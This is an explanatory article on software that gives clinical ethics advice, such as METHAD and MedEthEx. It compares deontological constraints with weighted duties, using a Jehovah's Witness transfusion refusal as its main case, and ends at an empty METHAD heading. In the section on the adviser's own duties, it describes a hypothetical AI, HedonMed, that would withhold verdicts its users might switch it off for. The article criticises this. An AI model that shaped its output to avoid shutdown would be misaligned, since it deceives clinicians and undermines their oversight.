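# Machine ethics advisers for clinical decisions: duties, design and accountability

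## What is a machine ethics adviser in medicine?

A machine ethics adviser is software that recommends what clinicians or carers ought to do in a particular case, gives its reasons, and leaves the decision to a person. Typical questions are whether doctors may treat a patient who has refused treatment, and who speaks for a patient who cannot speak. Many hospitals already have ethicists and ethics committees who advise on contested cases, a service called clinical ethics consultation. Academic prototypes of machine advisers date back to 2006 but have not entered clinical use. Some clinicians now put the same questions to general-purpose chatbots.

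### The transfusion case

The standard teaching case is a refusal of blood. Suppose a woman of 45 is bleeding from a stomach ulcer. Her doctors can close the ulcer, but she has lost so much blood that they expect her to die without a transfusion. With one, she would almost certainly recover. She is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses the transfusion. She is awake and calm, can repeat back what the doctors have told her, including that she will probably die, and explains that accepting blood would violate her faith. The surgeon wants to know whether he may transfuse her anyway.

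Most ethicists would tell the doctor not to override the patient's refusal. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) report broad agreement that doctors must not override a patient's substantial interest in deciding for herself, even when she will certainly die as a result, and they describe informed refusal as a legally protected right. This near-consensus makes the case a useful test, because an adviser that gets it wrong has failed on an easy question. Refusals also arise in practice. *Ethics Consult Trends Reveal the Best Targets for Education* reports that ethicists at Strong Memorial Hospital have seen more patients refuse recommended treatment, even when the likely outcome conflicts with the patients' own stated goals.

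A surgeon using METHAD, the prototype built by Meier and colleagues, would enter twenty inputs, which the team chose by looking at what ethics committees usually discuss. The medical inputs cover the patient's present health, her likely course without treatment, the gains in length and quality of life that treatment might bring, the harms it might do, and the odds of each. The others cover her willingness to take the risk, whether she would rather have a longer life or a better one, her age, her ability to decide, and any written instructions or relatives who know her wishes. For the bleeding woman, the medical inputs overwhelmingly support treatment, which would almost certainly give her decades of life at little risk, but the others record that she is an adult who understands her situation and refuses.

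METHAD returns a single number between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour). A surgeon would find an answer in words that sorted his options more useful. Giving the patient blood over her refusal would be impermissible, while treating her by every other means she accepts would be required. Speaking to her again in private, to make sure that nobody is pressuring her, would be preferable to simply noting the refusal. The answer would also include the fact it depends on, which is her ability to make this choice. If the surgeon had real doubts about that ability, the adviser should withhold a recommendation and escalate the case by passing it to a named person or committee.

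### Principles, capacity and who speaks for the patient

Most work on these systems starts from four principles that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Respect for autonomy requires the surgeon to honour the woman's refusal, while beneficence, the duty to do good, requires him to save her life. Nonmaleficence, the duty to do no harm, would count against holding her down to put in a line. Justice concerns the fair sharing of resources, for example when two patients need the last units of a rare blood type. The principles have no fixed ranking, though Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, observe that autonomy often takes precedence when they conflict.

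How much her refusal counts depends on her decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for oneself, reason about the options and communicate a choice. Capacity is specific to each decision, so a confused patient may be able to decide whether to take a painkiller but not whether to have an operation. Meier and colleagues note that clinicians usually judge capacity as either present or absent, although it comes in degrees and patients judged to lack it can often still express preferences.

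If the woman instead arrives unconscious but carries a signed card refusing blood, the card is an advance directive, meaning instructions she recorded while she had capacity, to be used if she lost it. In most jurisdictions, the directive is valid if she was an adult with full capacity when she signed it, she has not revoked it, and its instructions are lawful. Doctors should then normally follow it. Real directives are often vaguer, or describe a situation other than the one doctors face.

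If there is no card, the doctors turn to a surrogate who decides on the patient's behalf, typically the next of kin or someone a court has named. If this is her sister, she must report what the patient would have chosen, even if she would choose differently for herself. If nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, most legal systems require the doctors to act in her best interests, which here means giving the blood. The medical facts are the same in every case, but the right decision depends on whether the patient has a card and, if not, on what her sister remembers of her wishes. Software that uses only the clinical record will miss this information.

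### How clinical ethics consultation works now

An ethics consultation is meant "to support informed, deliberative decision making" by patients, families and staff, according to *Ethics Consultations* (2022), an opinion in the American Medical Association's code of ethics. The best picture of the practice comes from *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2021), a national survey that Fox, Danis and colleagues ran in 2017 and 2018. They drew a random sample of 600 general hospitals, weighted towards large ones, and 462 took part.

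Every hospital with an active service said that anyone involved in a case could request a consultation, but access is less even in practice. *Ethics Consult Requestors Validate Value of Ethicists, Voice Concerns About Access* describes families who could reach an ethicist only through their physician, and physicians who obstructed access because they thought a consultation unnecessary. Of the services that Fox and colleagues surveyed, 55% had to tell the attending physician that a consultation was under way, but only a quarter had to tell the patient or surrogate. In *The VALUE Study*, Masilla, Corsano and colleagues (2026) explain that at the Gemelli hospital in Rome, a physician formally files the request through the hospital's computer system, often on behalf of a nurse or relative, though a telephone line lets others call directly.

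The people who handle ethics consultations in US hospitals are mostly not ethicists. In about two thirds of hospitals, a small team usually takes the case; in the rest, a single consultant or the full committee does. Physicians and nurses each made up about a quarter of those doing the work, social workers and chaplains about a tenth each, and people described as ethicists or bioethicists 2%. About 8% had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and another 41% had taught themselves without formal supervision. The realistic comparison for a machine adviser in an average hospital is therefore a nurse, a doctor and a chaplain who learned ethics consultation on the job. Comparing it with a professional ethicist would hold it to a higher standard than the advice most patients get.

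The people who staff ethics services gather facts that a form would miss. About 93% of services often or always read the patient's chart, 70% often or always spoke one to one with the patient or family, and 63% often or always observed the patient directly. Direct involvement appears to be rarer in Britain. *Clinical ethics support services during the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK* found that patients and relatives seldom took part in ethics discussions.

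Figures on how quickly ethics consultations happen come from single hospitals. Kusterbeck reports that at one hospital most meetings happen within two days, and requests that cannot wait more than a few hours are rare. *When Clinicians Ask Urgent Ethical Questions Time Is of the Essence* describes another that replaced its committee, which could take weeks to convene, with a two-person team that must respond within 24 hours. The bleeding woman may not have 24 hours. An instant answer would be most useful in a case like hers, but the surgeon would also have the least time to check it.

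Ethics committees' advice is not binding. Under the AMA's professional guidance, which is not law, committees should advise and educate, and nobody should have to accept their recommendations, but physicians who depart from one should explain why. The Charity Commission's *UK Clinical Ethics Network* entry likewise describes British committees as advisory bodies, attached to the trusts that run public hospitals.

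Human consultants also do not always recommend a single course of action. On average across the services in the American survey, they recommended one best course in 46% of cases, set out a range of acceptable actions in 50%, and recommended nothing specific in 4%. A machine adviser that always gives one answer, or one number, would therefore be doing what human consultants do less than half the time.

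### The scarcity argument

Supporters of automation argue mainly that human ethics consultation is expensive and in short supply. Even a small consultation programme requires a hospital to recruit, fund and manage specialised staff, as *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* points out, and most hospitals are not large.

Ethics consultation is scarce in US general hospitals. Fox and colleagues estimated that these hospitals carried out about 68,000 case consultations a year, nearly double the 35,000 from their 1999–2000 survey. Almost all of the growth was in hospitals with 400 beds or more.

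| US general hospitals, 2017–2018 | Under 100 beds | 500 beds or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have an ethics consultation service | 76% | 98% |
| Median case consultations a year, where a service exists | 1 | 32 |
| Performed any case consultation in the past year | 55% | 98% |
| Respondents who called funding sufficient | 71% | 32% |

*The Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative Initial Findings* (Health Care Ethics USA, 2024) gives newer figures, for 2021. The 330 hospitals volunteered their data, so they probably take ethics more seriously than most. They reported 9,759 consultations for 2.78 million admissions, or roughly 3.5 per thousand. Hospitals with more than 500 beds averaged almost 160 consultations a year, while those with fewer than 25 beds averaged less than one. Together, the hospitals had just over 66 full-time ethics posts, about one for every five hospitals.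 About 93% of the ethics services at academic medical centres received funding, compared with 15% at community hospitals. Some institutions have since cut their ethics programmes, according to *Ethicists Want to Improve Consults but More and Better Data Are Needed*.

Ethics consultation is also limited in parts of Europe. Masilla and colleagues write that only a few Italian hospitals offer it; their own handled about 160 cases between 2024 and 2025. In Germany, *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams* found that 78% of hospices and 74% of outpatient palliative teams had access to a service, but most organised fewer than five consultations a year.

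A hospital with one ethics consultation a year may have few dilemmas, or it may have too few ethicists to handle them. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals: Determinants of Consultation Volume* (2021), a companion analysis of the American survey data, found that a hospital's size, teaching status and location affected the number of consultations through ethics staffing. This suggests that there is unmet need and that hiring ethicists would lead to more consultations. The last row of the table is evidence against unmet need, since small hospitals are the most content with their funding, though they may not know what they are missing. On balance the shortage of ethicists looks real, but this supports hiring ethicists as much as it supports licensing software.

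A hospital without an ethics service may lack more than ethical analysis. When Masilla and colleagues interviewed 28 health professionals who had used the Gemelli service, 71% mentioned emotional support, 68% communication with the family and 64% the consultant's role as a mediator. A machine adviser could give a rural hospital an analysis at three in the morning, but it is much less clear that it could handle a conversation with an angry family. It is also hard to say how good the human analysis is, because only 19% of US hospitals with an active service had a formal process for evaluating it, down from 28% in the earlier survey.

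### Telling the adviser apart from its neighbours

In the transfusion case, only the ethics adviser addresses whether the surgeon may go ahead. Other hospital software would produce facts, or guesses about facts. A diagnostic tool would help find where the woman is bleeding. A prognostic score would estimate her chance of dying without blood, and many hospitals are already rolling out such scores, according to *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*. If she were unconscious, a preference predictor would estimate what she would have chosen.

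Some predictive tools come close to being machine ethics advisers. The Mayo Clinic uses one that flags inpatients who may need palliative care, based on signals such as pain and caregiver stress. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI 'heat map' driving Mayo's palliative care expansion* reports that timely referrals rose by 44% in a randomised trial. The flags prompt conversations about what patients want, but the tool does not advise on what anyone ought to do when a patient and her doctors disagree.

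An adviser also differs from a machine that acts, because an adviser by definition only makes recommendations. A care robot that decides by itself whether to keep pressing a resident to take her tablets goes beyond advice. So do the agents that Lennerz (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, expects may soon take part in medical decisions with little or no real-time human oversight.

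Developers have built these advisers in three ways. Some systems learn from cases that ethicists have already judged. METHAD worked this way, as did its 2006 forerunner MedEthEx, which dealt with patients who refuse beneficial treatment. Others follow rules written by a programmer, for example that doctors must respect the choice of any adult with full capacity. The newest are language models, which are trained on enormous quantities of text and give advice in ordinary prose. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) audits their recommendations for differences between models.

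### What hospitals use in late 2026

No published hospital pilot of a machine ethics adviser was known as of October 2026, though unpublished trials may exist. Meier, Hein and colleagues call their work on METHAD a feasibility study. On the project's website, they suggest using such systems to train students, or to give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases too minor for an ethics committee.

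General-purpose language models, by contrast, are already used in hospitals. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the Mayo Clinic. About nine in ten survey respondents reported using the model, at first mostly for clinical reasoning and administrative tasks and later for documentation, summaries and research. The pilot was not designed to test ethics advice, but a clinician can ask a chatbot about a refused transfusion as easily as about a drug dose, and *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* reports that clinicians have begun to ask such ethical questions. The bioethicist Craig Klugman, quoted in the article, wants hospitals to teach staff the limits of these tools and to adopt policies stating that AI is no substitute for a human ethics consultant.

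## What does it mean to base the advice on duties?

An adviser based on duties considers what the surgeon would be doing to the bleeding woman as well as what would happen to her afterwards. Philosophers call this approach deontology, after the Greek word for duty. Its main rival, consequentialism, judges a choice only by its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that, on the most familiar deontological views, some choices are wrong however good their effects. A consequentialist can also object to giving the woman blood against her will, since it would terrify her and might estrange her from her congregation. But a consequentialist has to weigh those harms against perhaps forty more years of life, and may conclude that the surgeon should go ahead. A deontologist can hold that her refusal is enough to rule out the transfusion.

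Many duties are weaker than that, though, and the four principles of medical ethics are among them.

### Ross and Kant

The idea of a duty that can lose to another duty comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, whose *The Right and the Good* (1930) listed seven kinds: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit, doing good, improving oneself and not injuring others. He called them prima facie duties. Each counts for or against an act and would settle the matter if no other duty applied. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial reason should break the promise if doing so would let him prevent a serious accident. The promise still counts, so he ought to feel some compunction and make it up to the friend. Likewise, a surgeon who honours the woman's refusal still has a duty to help her, so he must offer every treatment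 she will accept.

Ross also thought that a slightly better outcome does not justify breaking a duty. Suppose that keeping a promise would do one person 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would do somebody else 1,001. Ross would keep the promise. He allowed that a much larger difference might justify breaking it, but gave no formula for how large. He considered the duty not to harm more binding than the duty to do good, and promises especially binding, but otherwise he saw no general rules for comparing duties. He thought people have to study the situation and form a "considered opinion (it is never more)", which may be an accurate description of moral judgement but is not something a programmer can implement.

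Immanuel Kant wanted a single principle, which he stated in several ways. In one version, people should act only on a rule that they could will everyone to follow. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, give the example of lying for convenience. If everybody did it, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would stop working. A surgeon who promises the woman a bloodless operation while planning to transfuse her under anaesthetic fails this test, because his deception works only if patients generally believe their doctors.

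In another version, from *Groundwork*, Kant says that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never only as a means. This is the usual source for the idea of respect for persons, but it does not clearly support every refusal of treatment. A forced transfusion is for the woman's own benefit, so the surgeon is not obviously using her as a means. To condemn it, one must add that she has a right to control her own body. Kant also argued that a man who kills himself to escape painful circumstances uses a person merely as a means. The woman is not trying to die, but a paralysed patient who wants his ventilator stopped because his life has become unbearable comes closer to what Kant condemned. Clinical ethics can therefore take respect for persons from Kant, but it needs another basis for a right to refuse treatment for any reason.

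### Absolute and threshold constraints

Kant held that some duties, such as telling the truth, have no exceptions. Today's absolutists hold that a constraint applies even if keeping it leads to disaster. Threshold deontologists think that a constraint applies only until keeping it would lead to a certain level of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of torturing an innocent person, which might be wrong as a way to save two lives but permissible as a way to save a thousand. Some philosophers favour one fixed threshold, and others favour a sliding scale on which worse wrongs need larger benefits to justify them.

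Nobody has a good account of where the threshold lies, or why it should be, say, a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. The sliding scale may also just be consequentialism with extra weight on what the agent does himself.

Under the near-consensus on the transfusion case, harm to the patient alone is never enough to override a competent refusal. If there is a threshold for overriding one, it must concern harm to other people, for example when someone with a lethal and contagious infection refuses to be isolated. A cautious designer could make the constraint absolute when only the patient is at risk, and have the adviser escalate the case when others are.

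Critics also find constraints paradoxical. If overriding a competent patient's refusal is bad, then overriding one refusal to prevent five others from being overridden should be an improvement, yet a constraint forbids it. Deontologists often reply that the duty is personal, so each surgeon answers for what he does to his own patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the wider problem, how to let numbers matter without becoming a consequentialist, as unsolved. The paradox should seldom arise in bedside advice, because forcibly transfusing one woman does not usually protect anyone else's refusal.

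### Weights and constraints

The four principles are prima facie duties in Ross's sense. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) point out in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that Beauchamp and Childress's scheme uses three of Ross's duties, adds respect for autonomy, and has no procedure for deciding between the four. A surgeon could therefore apply all four conscientiously and still transfuse the woman, judging that the duty to save her life was stronger in this case.

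The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if good outcomes can override prima facie duties, deontology is in danger of collapsing into consequentialism. Allowing only other duties to override a duty does little to prevent this in medicine, because beneficence is one of the duties, and good outcomes can still override the others through it.

The difference is easiest to see in a formula. A weighted adviser gives each option *a* a score *d* on each duty, multiplies the score by that duty's weight *w*, and adds up the results:

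S(*a*) = *w*₁*d*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*d*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ(*a*)

It then recommends the option with the highest total. A constrained adviser first removes every option that violates a constraint, then ranks the rest by their totals.

Suppose a designer scores beneficence in years of life gained, with a weight of 1, and scores a forced treatment at −1 on autonomy, with a weight of *w*. If transfusing the woman would give her *B* more years, forcing it on her scores *B* − *w*, and respecting her refusal scores 0. The weighted adviser recommends force whenever *B* is greater than *w*, so a large enough benefit will outweigh any finite *w* the designer chooses. The invented figures below show what happens as the benefit grows.

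| Proposed act, against a competent refusal | Years of life gained | Autonomy weight 30 | Autonomy weight 100 | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfuse a woman of 70 | 15 | Do not | Do not | Do not |
| Transfuse a woman of 45 | 40 | Transfuse | Do not | Do not |
| Take a woman's rare blood to save three strangers | 120 | Take it | Take it | Do not |

With a weight of 30, the woman could refuse blood only from about age 55, when she would have fewer years left to lose. With a weight of 100, her doctors could not override her refusal, but her blood could still be taken against her will for three strangers who need it.

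Raising the weight further also exaggerates trivial intrusions. Suppose that asking the woman once more, in private, whether she is sure scores −0.5 on autonomy. At a weight of 100, asking loses 50 points, which outweighs the 40 years she would gain if she changed her mind, so the adviser would tell the surgeon not to ask. A constraint against forced treatment would still allow him to ask.

Hooker and Kim make a similar argument about a company that gets an innocent manager sent to prison to raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, a weighted system has to score the wrong done to her at −10,001 to prevent it, whereas −2 is enough if there is only one shareholder. But the company does the same thing to her in both cases, so it is hard to see why the score should change.

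They present this as an objection to the Andersons' work, where it only partly succeeds. Anderson and colleagues had already rejected fixed weights as too crude to capture how duties interact. MedEthEx, the adviser they built, scored each duty between −2 and +2 and learned its principle from judged cases. In the part of that principle that covers a fully autonomous refusal, the limits on harm are set at the lowest values the scale allows, so no harm the system can record will override the refusal. MedEthEx also chose only between accepting a refusal and trying again to change the patient's mind. Forced treatment was never an option, so the designers had imposed the most important constraint themselves before the software compared anything.

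Constraints also create problems. The advice now depends entirely on whether the woman has decision-making capacity, and it reverses if that judgment changes. A weighted adviser could instead give her refusal less weight as doubts about her capacity grew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deontologists have only recently begun to ask what to do when it is uncertain whether an act would violate a constraint. Constraints can also conflict. If a designer treats both keeping a patient's secrets and protecting third parties as constraints, and a patient's secret endangers his partner, the adviser may rule out every option. It should then escalate the case.

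On balance, it is better to treat respect for a competent refusal as a constraint than as a duty to be weighed against others. The errors a constraint risks come from misjudging whether the patient has capacity, which clinicians can investigate. An adviser that weighs duties can have every fact right and still recommend physically restraining a patient to treat her against her will.

### Withdrawing treatment and sedating the dying

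Applying a rule against killing patients requires deciding what counts as killing. For example, a man with motor neurone disease might ask his doctors to switch off the ventilator that keeps him breathing. Many deontologists accept a doctrine of doing and allowing, on which causing a death is harder to justify than failing to prevent one. Never starting the ventilator would be allowing him to die, but switching it off looks more like causing his death, because he dies after somebody presses a button.

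The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an account on which turning off a ventilator can still count as allowing the patient to die. Doctors who remove a defence against death that they provided are returning the patient to the position he would otherwise have been in. A greedy nephew who pressed the same button would be killing him, since the nephew never provided the machine. The account also requires that the doctors could justifiably have given the ventilator to another patient who would have benefited, had they known at the start what they know now. This condition seems irrelevant when the patient himself refuses the ventilator, because his refusal is a good enough reason to stop whether or not anyone else needs one.

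The main objection is that the distinction has no moral importance. Philosophers such as James Rachels argue that letting someone die when one could easily save him is as bad as killing him, and others hold that an omission is one way of causing a death. Defenders reply that without the distinction, duties become impossibly broad. A doctor who could save either one patient or two, but not all three, would break the rule against killing no matter what she chose. The adviser does not have to settle this for the man on the ventilator, because continuing to ventilate him would violate his refusal anyway. The question matters more for an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows, because classifying an option as "killing" could rule it out when the doctors ought to consider it.

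A dying patient is fighting for breath, and her doctor can relieve the distress with a dose of sedative that he believes may shorten her life. Under the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, he must not intend her death, either as his goal or as a means to another goal. He may give a drug that he foresees could hasten her death if the benefit is great enough. So he may sedate her to relieve the breathlessness, but he must not give a lethal dose so that death will end it.

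Critics such as Jonathan Bennett reply that foreseeing a death with certainty cannot be told apart from intending it. A doctor who wants the patient dead can also evade the doctrine by saying that he was only treating her breathlessness. The best response is to ask whether the plan depends on the patient's death. Sedation would still relieve her if she lived another week, while a lethal dose given to end her suffering succeeds only if she dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deontologists who apply a similar test when one person is harmed to help others, without considering the agent's state of mind. Such a test would suit software, which cannot read a doctor's intentions but can check whether the dose fits the symptoms.

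### Should an adviser be built on Ross at all?

Michael and Susan Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, did not start with Ross. Their first program, Jeremy, was utilitarian. For each person an action affected, the user estimated the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from +2 to −2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and the program multiplied the two and added up the results. Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, but they rejected the theory because it could permit killing one person to save five. Their case for Ross then runs roughly as follows:

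1. A good theory is consistent, complete and practical, and agrees with the intuitions of expert ethicists.
2. Theories with a single absolute principle fail, because obligations really do pull in different directions.
3. Ross's duties capture those obligations and allow for exceptions, but he left conflicts between them to intuition, which lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing.
4. The best theory therefore combines several prima facie duties with a decision procedure, which software can learn from cases on which ethicists agree.

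Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, attack the third step. The Andersons count it in Ross's favour that his theory allows "needed exceptions" to rules. Lucas and Comstock accuse them of begging the question, because a moral theory should determine whether people are right to make those exceptions. They argue that people have one overriding duty, which is to satisfice expected welfare, meaning to bring about enough happiness even if not the most possible. Because they hold that artificial agents have the same duties as people, they conclude that artificial agents have this overriding duty too.

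The charge of question-begging is partly fair. If agreement with ethicists' intuitions is one of the tests, a theory designed around intuitions can be expected to pass it. But Ross held that the moral convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, as observations are the data of science, and that we may reject some only when they conflict with others that survive reflection better. Lucas and Comstock concede that they begin from expert intuitions too, and ask where else anyone could begin. They also recommend their theory on the grounds that it gives intuitively correct verdicts in familiar cases. Their charge therefore weakens one argument for Ross's theory but doesn't support utilitarianism.

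Both of their premises are open to doubt. Satisficing has much the same problem as threshold deontology, since it is unclear how much welfare is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that satisficing seems to let people prevent further good for no reason once they have reached the required level. On the second premise, Lucas and Comstock consider whether machines might have an extra duty to defer to human judgement, but dismiss the idea because human judgement is prejudiced. Duties often depend on roles, however. A surgeon owes his patient things that a passer-by does not, and an adviser could have a duty to leave the decision to the surgeon, even if its own judgement were better, because he is the one who has to answer for what happens.

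The practical disagreement is about patients like the bleeding woman. Lucas and Comstock imagine a future machine called HedonMed, which treats autonomy as one important part of welfare and overrides it in the rare cases when welfare requires it. They say that HedonMed would agree with the Andersons' system about an elderly patient who has not taken her medicine. A refusal of blood is a much harder case, because the patient stands to gain decades of life from a transfusion. They do not address this case, and in a note they set aside the question of how far a machine's decisions must agree with a patient's religious views.

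Hooker and Kim agree with the Andersons that an adviser needs deontological elements, but object to relying on intuition. They say that irrelevant details of a situation can sway people's intuitions, and that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else. Their evidence for the second claim is indirect. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite compares ethicists' behaviour with their stated beliefs and does not test their intuitions about cases. They also argue that it is inconsistent to build machines because people make mistakes and then train the machines on human judgement. This argument is too quick, because people who make mistakes can still be good judges. Drivers who crash through inattention still judge reliably what a crash is, and ethicists' considered verdicts could likewise help a tired surgeon.

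Hooker and Kim's strongest point is that a system built on expert agreement gives no guidance when the experts disagree. The Andersons would not let a machine choose in such cases, and Hooker and Kim answer that not choosing is itself a choice. This is a serious problem for a robot that has to act, but less serious for an adviser, which can tell the surgeon that ethicists are divided and escalate the case.

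Hooker and Kim would instead derive rules from what it takes for an agent's reasons to be consistent. They use utility only to choose among actions that have already passed their tests of universalisation and respect for autonomy, so they propose a constrained adviser. Their approach may still depend on intuition. For example, they conclude that reporting a patient's missed medicine to a supervisor against the patient's wishes does not in itself violate his autonomy, because he has only a preference about the report, not a plan of action that it would obstruct. Many clinicians would find this conclusion intuitively wrong and infer that the definition of autonomy is too narrow.

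### The adviser's own duties

All the duties discussed so far belong to the clinician. An adviser that ranks the surgeon's options perfectly could still deceive him, leak the woman's secrets or manipulate him into doing the right thing, so it also needs constraints on its own output. Strictly speaking, these constraints bind people rather than the machine. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the moral agent and hold that the machine's rules must be ones a person could ethically install.

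Truthfulness is the easiest duty to justify. Ross traced the duty not to lie to an implicit promise that people make when they enter a conversation, and a hospital that gives its staff an adviser to consult invites the same expectation. HedonMed would not meet it. According to Lucas and Comstock, it would have a decisive reason to withhold any verdict that its users would find inhumane enough to switch it off. A surgeon could then never be sure whether the verdict he read was the machine's actual conclusion or one that it predicted he would tolerate.

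Confidentiality needs a separate rule because Hooker and Kim's test of autonomy would not provide one. The woman may not want her employer to know about her faith or illness, but that too is only a preference. The adviser should use the details of her case to answer the surgeon, and should not share them with anyone who has no part in her care or in reviewing the decision.

A ban on manipulation would require the adviser to persuade only with reasons the surgeon can check. This can conflict with protecting the patient. Suppose the surgeon is about to transfuse the woman against her will, and the adviser could stop him by falsely claiming that he is certain to go to prison. If truthfulness is a constraint, the adviser may not make that claim. It can tell him that the transfusion is impermissible, explain why, and alert whoever the hospital has named to handle such cases.

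## Can an adviser learn duties from past cases?

Ross left people to judge what to do when duties conflict. MedEthEx (2006) and METHAD (2022) each search for a rule that reproduces ethicists' past judgements, then apply it to new patients. Both had to handle cases in which competent patients refused life-saving treatment. MedEthEx, though much simpler, had less trouble with these cases, partly because its designers gave it an easier problem.

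### MedEthEx

MedEthEx covers a single dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and colleagues treat trying again as a serious option because a competent adult can still refuse for poor reasons. They call a refusal fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of pressure. This pressure may be external, such as other people's demands or a lack of money, or internal, such as pain, medication or irrational fears that will probably pass.

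The clinician answers questions about the case, and the program turns the answers into scores for each action on three duties. For nonmaleficence, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe harm that the clinician could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent such harm. The beneficence scores use the same scale for improvements in the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the clinician believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not.

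The team trained the program on four cases. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the score for accepting the refusal and the second is the score for trying again.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An antibiotic for an infection that will probably kill him; long-standing religious beliefs | −2 / +2 | −2 / +2 | +2 / −1 | Accept |
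| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus; false rumours that it is unsafe | 0 / 0 | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few fairly painless months; he has convinced himself he has no cancer | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery to remove a disfiguring growth; he is resigned to being an outcast and probably depressed | 0 / 0 | −2 / +2 | +1 / −1 | Try again |

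The patient who refuses the antibiotic is in much the same position as the bleeding woman, and he gets the answer most ethicists would give her. The verdict on the patient who believed the rumours is more doubtful, and a program that learns from verdicts will learn the doubtful ones too. Anderson and colleagues reason that the drug would do too little good to justify pressing him, but a refusal based on false information is hardly informed, and the doctor might be able to correct the mistake in a minute.

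MedEthEx learns from these cases when one action "supersedes" another, meaning it is ethically preferable. For each duty, it subtracts one action's score from the other's. In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal scores 4 lower on nonmaleficence, 4 lower on beneficence and 3 higher on autonomy.

The learning technique, inductive logic programming, searches for if-then rules that hold for every positive example and no negative one. The four verdicts were the positive examples. The team made the negative examples by swapping the actions, so the program also learned that trying again does not supersede accepting in the antibiotic case. The program then started from each positive example and broadened a rule, stopping before it covered a negative example.

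MedEthEx ended up with four rules, and satisfying any of them is enough. One action supersedes another if it is:

- at least 3 better on autonomy, whatever happens on the other duties;
- at most 1 worse on nonmaleficence, at most 3 worse on beneficence and at most 1 worse on autonomy;
- at least 1 better on nonmaleficence and at most 2 worse on autonomy; or
- at least 3 better on beneficence and at most 2 worse on autonomy.

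A clinician should challenge a patient's refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

The scores allow 18 different cases, combining three levels of harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy. Anderson and colleagues report that the principle learned from four of them covers the other fourteen. Nine of the 18 are fully autonomous refusals, and the antibiotic verdict settles all nine because that case combines the greatest harm and the greatest lost benefit on the scale. If the doctor should accept the refusal there, he should also accept a fully autonomous refusal when less is at stake. In effect, one well-chosen case gave MedEthEx a constraint against overriding such refusals.

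The rest of the principle has weaker support. Anderson and colleagues say it supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good, because any harm justifies trying again, while a lost benefit does so only if it is large. But the four verdicts fit equally well with a rule that the doctor should try again whenever harm and lost benefit, counted equally, add up to 2 or more. The two rules differ for a patient who would suffer some harm but lose no benefit, and none of the four cases involves such a patient. MedEthEx recommends trying again in that situation because its learning method is biased toward rules with few conditions. Anderson and colleagues accept that answer, but they report no outside ethicist's opinion of it.

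The surgeon also has to make much of the ethical judgment himself before the program can apply its principle. When he answers its questions, he has to decide whether the bleeding woman's refusal is fully autonomous. It is if her faith is her own, but perhaps not if she is afraid of what her congregation would do.

### Why no set of weights fits the verdicts

The article in which Anderson and colleagues rejected fixed weights does not prove that they fail, but a proof follows from the table with a little arithmetic. Let *a*, *n* and *b* be the weights on autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence. For a weighted sum to accept the refusal of the antibiotic, the gain on autonomy has to outweigh the losses on the other two duties:

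3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*)

For it to recommend trying again with the cancer patient, the reverse must be true at lower stakes:

2*a* < 2(*n* + *b*), so *a* < *n* + *b*

Two of the verdicts require *a* to be greater than *b* but less than 2*b*, so *a* and *b* must both be positive. A third requires *a* to be less than *n* + *b*, so *n* + *b* is also positive and 3*a* is less than 3(*n* + *b*). The fourth requires 3*a* to be greater than 4(*n* + *b*), which is then impossible. No weighted sum of these scores can therefore reproduce all four verdicts.

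The reason is that the verdicts contain a threshold. Moderate harm is enough to justify challenging a partly autonomous refusal, but even death is not enough to justify challenging a fully autonomous one. Going from partly to fully autonomous adds only one point to the score for accepting the refusal, and a weighted sum treats that point like any other.

A designer could make the weighted sum agree with MedEthEx in all 18 cases by changing the scores. For example, accepting a fully autonomous refusal could score 8 instead of 2, with weights of 2 for nonmaleficence, 1 for beneficence and 1.5 for autonomy. But the designer would have set the threshold by hand, and it would fail if the scale of harm, which stops at 2, gained a third level. Doctors following the sum would then press patients whose refusals are fully autonomous.

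### METHAD

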